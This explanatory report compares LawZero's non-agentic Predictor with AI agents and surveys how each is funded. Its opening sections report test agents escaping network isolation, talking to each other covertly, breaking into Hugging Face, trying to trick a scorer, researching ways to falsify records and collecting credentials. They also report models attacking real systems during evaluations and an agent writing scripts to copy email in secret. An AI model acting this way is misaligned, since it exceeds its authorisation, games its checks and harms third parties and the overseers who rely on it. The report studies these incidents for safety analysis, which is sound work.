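Nobody has yet built a system like LawZero's Predictor and tested it against an equally capable agent, so these comparisons are all indirect. They combine evidence about agents, mainly from accidents, with evidence about the answers ordinary chatbots give.

### Agents that broke into real systems

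In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents found ways to communicate and get online, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. No human had directed them to do either.

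METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on an improvised message board, of which about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They had found a way to produce the correct answers within hours, but believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. The scorer didn't check this, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

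OpenAI traced this behaviour partly to training. An earlier training run had reinforced some kinds of cheating, such as searching for hidden files and evaluation code. The agents also rarely gave up. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began as a side effect of training agents to work in teams. The agents could run code and had access to a shared server for installing software, which they used both to exchange messages and to reach the internet.

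Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which its Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open, so the models did not have to break out. They had been instructed to break into a fictional target and told in the prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access.

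The three models behaved differently. One recognised that its target was real and carried on. Another noted that publishing malicious software would be a real attack if the internet were real, but concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. The software ran on 15 real systems. The newest model stopped when it realised its target was real, but it had already broken in. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident.

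These events are strong evidence that agents can take serious unauthorised action, but weaker evidence that they have hidden goals. Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and considered the incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures. OpenAI's agents were pursuing a high score, which training had taught them to do. They researched ways to falsify their own records, but Greenblatt (2026) wrote in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

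One of OpenAI's findings does support theorists' long-standing prediction that almost any goal would give a capable agent a reason to seek power. Some agents, whose goal was only to pass a test, stopped working on their own tasks and began to collect access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group.

The incidents don't show how often agents behave this way in ordinary use, because both companies had reduced the usual safeguards and were asking the models to hack something. Anthropic's six runs are about one in 23,500 of those it reviewed. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so many long transcripts to review that they relied heavily on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. METR has also documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, and wants investigators to establish which motives and training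 conditions caused the most serious ones.

### Could a non-agent have caused the same events?

A non-agent could not have caused the Hugging Face attack by itself. The Predictor might correctly estimate that a leaked password would work, but it cannot log in. Someone would have to use the password themselves or connect the Predictor to a program that used it. In the second case, the whole system would be an agent.

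The attack also suggests that limiting affordances is not enough. OpenAI had cut off the internet and kept the agents apart, but the agents got around both restrictions because doing so seemed likely to help them pass. A system that wasn't pursuing a high score would have had no reason to look for a way out. This supports LawZero's decision to restrict goals as well as affordances. Developers who train a chatbot on outcomes and then disconnect its tools have restricted only its affordances.

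Anthropic's incidents depended more on a mistaken belief, which a person could share. A tester who thought the network was closed might have followed a non-agent's advice and attacked a real company. But before one model could publish malicious software, it had to register an email account, and it tried to get money for a phone number in the process. Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realised by then that this was no longer just a test. Requiring a person to carry out each step would therefore probably have prevented this incident, the most elaborate of the three.

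Some non-agents could still produce dangerous material. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI disclosed in November 2026 that an agent had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. OpenAI suspected that the behaviour came from training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in text. A non-agent that writes code could produce the same scripts, although a system that returns only probabilities could not. A user who ran the scripts without reading them would then cause the harm.

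### How persuasive are answers alone?

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how persuasive AI can be in text conversations. The researchers, several of them from Oxford University and the UK's AI Security Institute, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A comparison group had a neutral chat instead.

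Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than the neutral chat did. They had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win £1,000. The AI systems still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Of the people who began by opposing a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

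In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. The participants were online volunteers talking to strangers, and outside a paid study few people would spend 14 minutes discussing a policy with a chatbot.

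The AI systems were ordinary chatbots, such as Claude and ChatGPT, whose prompts gave them the goal of persuading. Like an oracle, they could only write to one person. The experiments therefore show that an oracle's answers could be very persuasive, but they don't show that an oracle would try to persuade anyone. A system that learned only from fixed records would have less reason to try, although a user could still ask it to write propaganda.

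Limiting the length of an oracle's answers would reduce the risk of manipulation. The chatbots normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held a chatbot to human length and speed, it was only as persuasive as debaters who had trained against the AI. This supports the idea behind the low-bandwidth oracle, although that design limits answers far more strictly. Those debaters still moved opinions by 9.7 points, so messages of about 55 words can still be highly manipulative. An oracle that gives only a probability would have far less scope to manipulate people, though its answer could still start a bank run.

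### How much do answers help a criminal?

The best evidence on whether chatbot answers help beginners do dangerous laboratory work comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half the participants could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading chatbots of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

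Of the 77 people with chatbots, 4 completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without. The chatbot group did better on four of the five individual tasks and usually got further through the steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results afterwards, they estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial doesn't show that chatbots are harmless. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the actual rates were so low that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They warn against using the results to estimate the worst case, because models and users' skills are improving. The trial also left out much of what a real attacker would have to do, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

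Answers helped much more when all the work was done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The chatbots alone often did better than the novices using them.

That last result suggests where agency would make misuse more dangerous. In a laboratory, a criminal with an agent still needs someone with practical skills, unless the agent can control automated equipment. On a computer, the human may be the main limitation, and an agent can work without one. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents posted 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Someone who read one a minute for eight hours a day would need about 146 days to get through them.

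A trial could measure part of this difference by setting harmless tasks for two groups, one using an agent and the other using the same model without tools. It would show how much access to tools matters, but not the effect of training a system without goals, because both groups would use the same trained model.

Agents can have guardrails against misuse too, so guardrails don't give non-agents a clear advantage. In Zhang's study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed despite the models' safeguards.

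### Mistakes and the people who trust them

An AI without goals can still be wrong. In the biology trial, the chatbots often gave incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People who used them submitted their first requests for materials sooner than people who didn't, but were about as likely to request the right ones. An agent with the same faults might have placed the orders itself. Agency makes such mistakes more harmful mainly by removing the chance for someone to notice them before the AI acts.

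The pause between a system's recommendation and a person's action reduces risk only if someone uses it to check the recommendation. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 20 are wrong. If a reviewer catches half the mistakes, people act on 10 of them. If the reviewer has grown used to good advice and approves everything, people act on all 20, as an agent would.

The two studies give different impressions of how well people judge a chatbot's reliability. In the persuasion experiments, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people whose chatbot made more inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think it had lied. In the biology trial, people who used chatbots considered them less helpful in the eighth week than in the second, while those without access became more convinced that chatbots would have helped them. A likely explanation is that the laboratory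 gave people feedback, because cells die if the advice is bad, whereas people who accept a false claim about economic policy get no such obvious sign that it was wrong.

Over-reliance may therefore be worst on the questions where an oracle would be most useful, such as the long-term effects of a policy. A reputation for honesty could make it worse, because people would have good reason to check the system less. Nobody has tested this with a system built to be non-agentic.

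### Who controls the system?

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest two ways persuasive AI could concentrate power. Wealthy campaigns, companies and governments could use the best systems to replace the professional persuaders they now employ. Even if everyone had equal access, the companies that build the systems could decide which positions the systems will argue for. The researchers also point out that cheap persuasion might help small charities compete with richer rivals.

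The same reasoning applies to a system that only predicts. A government with much better forecasts than its opponents could anticipate their protests or find the cheapest way to win an election. The Predictor would not be trying to help the government, but it would still answer unless someone had set a guardrail to treat this use as harm. An agent would probably be more dangerous if the same government used it, because it could do work that otherwise requires many people, some of whom might object. These claims rest on argument, since neither the persuasion study nor the biology trial measured a shift in power.

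### Effects on the rest of AI

Non-agentic research could also change how quickly and carefully other people build agents. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed using the Scientist AI to help human scientists, to check the actions of agents, and to help researchers build superintelligent AI more safely. They argued that scientists could use its predictions to design experiments, so scientific discovery would not need agents trained by reinforcement learning. If that is right, a hospital or a laboratory could get much of the benefit of advanced AI without the risk of a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

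A better predictor can also be used to build a better agent. LawZero's research probably adds little to this risk for now, because companies already have strong commercial reasons to build agents and the Predictor doesn't exist yet. The risk would grow if the Predictor proved more accurate than existing models and LawZero published enough for others to copy it.

False assurance seems the more serious problem. Bengio and colleagues say explicitly that their theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes or misuse, but a customer who hears that an AI is "safe by design" may not know that. The 2026 incidents show how misplaced confidence can lead experienced developers to take risks. To measure what its models could do, Anthropic ran them without the safeguards it uses for the public. That is safe only in a closed test environment, and Anthropic didn't know this one was open. It later said those safeguards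 would have blocked the behaviour.

A guardrail could have the same effect on a company deciding how many agents to use. Suppose it blocks 90% of harmful actions, and the company is so reassured that it runs 20 times as many agents. The total number of harmful actions then doubles, even though each agent takes a tenth as many. Nobody knows whether companies would react this strongly, but a guardrail's success rate alone doesn't show that it reduces harm overall.

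## Who pays for this research, and how does that compare with work on agents?

Governments have promised most of the money publicly announced for non-agentic AI, though charities paid for LawZero's first year. The comparison below with research on agents counts money that funders have publicly committed to a named organisation or programme. Annual spending would be the best measure, but funders usually announce totals.

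A programme counts as non-agentic here if it mainly aims to develop one of the designs described so far, even if people would use the result to guard agents. Work on aligning or controlling existing kinds of AI counts as research on current models. Conversions to US dollars use approximate exchange rates from June 2025 of C$1.37 and £0.74 to the dollar.

### LawZero

LawZero launched in June 2025 with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million (Waters, 2025, *Nonprofit LawZero to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI*). Its first donors included Skype founding engineer Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The Gates Foundation later gave a grant for new benchmarks and algorithms. The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* reported that LawZero did not disclose the amount but said it had raised more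 than US$35 million in total. That was about US$5 million more than at the launch, so the grant was probably not much larger than that.

In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* gave the launch funding as $40 million without naming a currency. This is almost certainly the same US$30 million expressed in Canadian dollars, since Be Giant is a Canadian publication and US$30 million was worth about C$41 million at the time of launch.

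The big increase came from governments. *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported in February that the Canadian government had signed a letter of intent to support LawZero, which wanted to grow to more than 200 staff. In September, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million (about US$220 million) from Canada and Germany. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* described the full amount as secured, but "up to" means the total could be lower. The announcement didn't specify each country's share or how many years the money would cover.

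The money will help pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada. LawZero presented the funding as a sign of "strong confidence" in its technical approach. The ministers' statements emphasized national control of AI at least as much as the technical approach, and one also mentioned jobs. Governments with those aims might have funded a domestic AI laboratory even if they doubted its theorem.

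### ARIA and the funds for current models

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is the other large commitment. *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* reported a budget of £59 million. If ARIA spends this evenly from 2024 to the end of 2027, it comes to about £15 million a year.

ARIA may not have awarded all of the announced budget. ARIA's *Funded projects* still listed the programme's funding as open in September 2026. The cancelled machine learning project accounted for £18 million, almost a third of the budget, but that money stayed within the programme. Dalrymple said in ARIA (2025) that even before he cancelled the project, he thought ARIA would probably reject every applicant.

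The Alignment Project, run by the UK's AI Security Institute, is one of the main public funds for research on current models. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, it had over £27 million available by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries, and a second round was due that summer. If the first round had used all the money, the average grant would have been about £450,000.

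Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, promised US$250 million of computing capacity over five years for AI safety research in the UK, as Radar Digital's *Nvidia announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK* reported in October 2026. Nvidia had not yet decided how laboratories would share the capacity, so it could support research on non-agentic AI or on agents.

| Commitment | Subject | Amount | Period | Approximate US dollars |
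|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donations to LawZero | Non-agentic | Over US$35 million | From 2025 | 35 million |
| Canada and Germany to LawZero | Non-agentic | Up to C$300 million | Not specified | 220 million |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | Non-agentic | £59 million | 2024–2027 | 80 million |
| Alignment Project | Current models | Over £27 million | From 2025 | 36 million |
| Nvidia's computing for UK research | Either | US$250 million | Five years | 250 million |

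Research on current models probably has more funding than non-agentic research, although by this count it has only US$36 million and non-agentic research has about US$335 million.

### Why the totals mislead

The biggest omission is what AI companies spend on their own safety research. They rarely publish these figures. Anthropic's review of its own test runs, for example, was research on the safety of agents, but no public fund paid for it. If three companies each employed 100 safety researchers at an annual cost of US$1 million per person, including computing, they would spend US$300 million a year. That is almost as much as all the non-agentic commitments in the table, which cover several years.

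Rob Wiblin told Bengio in the 80,000 Hours interview that he thought most people entering technical AI safety had chosen to work on improving current systems. This is only his impression, but he follows the field closely, and the companies developing those systems do hire many of the people entering the field.

The table also leaves out Coefficient Giving's grants for technical safety research and smaller grants for work on oracles, process supervision and verification. Ought, which argued for process supervision, would be hard to include even with full accounts, because its research assistant, Elicit, became a commercial product. Money invested in improving that product does not necessarily fund safety research.

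Budgets that cover different periods are also hard to compare. If LawZero receives C$300 million over three years, that is about US$73 million a year, but over ten years it is only US$22 million. Nvidia's promise is worth US$50 million a year, so it could be larger or smaller than LawZero's government funding.

Some research applies to both agents and non-agentic AI. A better verifier could check a power grid's schedule or the code an agent writes. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, could reveal a chatbot's hidden goals or help test whether the Predictor has any. The funders overlap too. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists ARIA and Schmidt Sciences among the Alignment Project's supporters and Bengio among its advisers. *Introducing LawZero* already included designing safe agents among Bengio's aims, so even LawZero's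 budget is not purely for non-agentic research.

All of these sums are tiny compared with the industry's total spending. Wiblin said that AI companies are together spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing infrastructure and training. If the total were only $200 billion, all the money that donors and governments have given or promised LawZero would equal about 0.13% of it.

### What a competitive Scientist AI would cost

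When he spoke to 80,000 Hours, Bengio had raised about US$35 million from philanthropy and expected government support to bring the total into the hundreds of millions soon. He thought that would pay for a proof of concept, but that training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions. LawZero's donations and government funding would cover about an eighth of a US$2 billion model, even if LawZero spent all of the money on it.

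If LawZero employed 200 people at US$300,000 each, salaries would use up the government money in less than four years. It will also have plenty of other expenses.

Bengio doesn't expect a Scientist AI to cost much more to train than an ordinary model of the same size. It could use the same kind of network and the same basic training techniques, with a different objective and relabelled data. But competitive models are expensive to train, and somebody would have to pay for another one. He hopes a successful proof of concept would persuade companies, governments or philanthropists to fund it.

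He described two ways to provide that proof. One was that LawZero could train a small model, with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, from scratch and compare it with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data. The small model wouldn't be commercially competitive, but the comparison would show whether LawZero's method makes a model more honest or less capable.

The other way is to take a larger existing model, preferably one that has not yet had reinforcement learning, and fine-tune it on LawZero's objective. This is much cheaper than training a model of that size from scratch, but Bengio's mathematical guarantees would no longer apply. Researchers would instead measure whether deception falls as fine-tuning continues.

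They would also have to show that the model keeps its abilities, which has proved difficult. LawZero found that most openly available models it tried scored worse on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on any data. Bengio suspects that the models' developers had fitted them too closely to the benchmarks. If so, a lower score after LawZero's training might mean only that the model had lost that fit. A fair experiment would need new tests, or a second copy of the model to compare it with, fine-tuned for just as long on ordinary data.

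### Would it arrive too late?

Companies are improving agents quickly and want to use them to develop the next generation of AI. Wiblin suggested these companies might dismiss the Scientist AI as nice in theory but a distraction when time is so short. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant, and Bengio expects the agentic version to take years.

In January 2026, Yoshua Bengio said the work could be done "in a reasonable number of years", before misaligned AI becomes powerful enough to cause terrible problems (Goldman, 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*). He admitted that this optimism was uncommon among people who focus on catastrophic risks.

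Bengio's main answer is that LawZero can be useful before it finishes its programme. It plans to first release its data-labelling method and a guardrail that is either small or fine-tuned from an existing model. Companies could add this guardrail to the monitors they already use, which might reduce the risk enough to gain time for the rest of the programme.

This is a good answer to the claim that LawZero could achieve nothing in time, but the versions that could arrive soonest also have the weakest safety case. Bengio expects that an early system probably won't meet all the conditions of his mathematics. If very capable agents arrive within a year or two, LawZero may be able to offer a useful extra monitor, but probably not the full-scale predictor its theorem describes.

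ARIA's cancelled project risked being too late in another way, because general models seemed likely to overtake it before it could finish. LawZero faces less of this risk because it can adopt other developers' improvements to networks and memory, and a more capable agent would not make an honest monitor unnecessary.

Even when a guardrail is finished, companies still have to use it. Wiblin worried that they were working so frantically that they might not be able to consider LawZero's results. Bengio agreed that they might not pay attention, and thought attention was even scarcer than money. He hopes strong evidence, public concern and legal liability will make them take notice.

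### Should funders move money towards it?

Wiblin offered an argument for concentrating on current systems. If the chance of disaster is 50% and fixing the worst faults in existing AI would reduce it to 10%, that reduction of 40 percentage points is worth four times as much as eliminating the remaining 10%. He gave these numbers to explain the reasoning of many safety researchers, not as measurements.

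The argument would be persuasive if funders had to choose one approach for the whole field, but most only decide where to spend their next grant. Suppose another US$100 million would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points if spent on current systems, where companies already do a lot of work. If the remaining risk is 10%, the same money would achieve as much by making the Scientist AI one percentage point more likely to eliminate it. Nobody knows the real figures, but the example shows how a project that will probably fail could still be a reasonable investment.

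Bengio argues for funding both kinds of research. He describes the companies' current approach as a game of cat and mouse, in which each fix works only until an AI becomes clever enough to evade it. Advanced models can sometimes detect when they are being tested, so developers may wrongly believe that their fixes have worked. If many methods for current systems share this weakness, a different approach is worth more than its chance of success alone would suggest, because it may work when the others fail together.

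Commercial incentives are another reason to direct public money towards non-agentic AI. Companies need their agents to be reliable enough to sell, so they will fund some safety research on them anyway. They have less reason to pay for an alternative that could take years. Bengio expects the Scientist AI to be more capable as well as safer, and Wiblin asked why, if that were true, companies weren't already investing in it. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics and that companies were too focused on small improvements to their existing methods. The first reason became weaker when LawZero published its theorem in July 2026.

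Bengio also argues that even a 1% chance of everyone dying is unacceptable, so society should try any promising solution. This is a strong reason to spend more on AI safety, but not a reason to choose LawZero over another project, since researchers working on current systems could make the same argument. He warns that people at AI companies are biased towards believing that their own work will succeed, and acknowledges that he has this bias too.

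Moving money away from work on current agents would do immediate harm, because agents have already broken into real companies and a predictor that might be ready in several years won't prevent the next break-in. LawZero is also much less short of money than it was in 2025, and, having started with 15 researchers, it may struggle to spend hundreds of millions well. A donor who wants to support non-agentic AI could do more by funding neglected alternatives, such as counterfactual oracles and competing forecasters. Researchers have tested these mostly on small problems, and trying them on larger models would cost far less than building a full-scale Scientist AI.

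The strongest case is for funding cheap comparisons between small models first. If one trained by LawZero's method is clearly more honest than an ordinary one and about as capable, governments will have a much better reason to spend billions on a large version. Otherwise, they can spend the money on something else.
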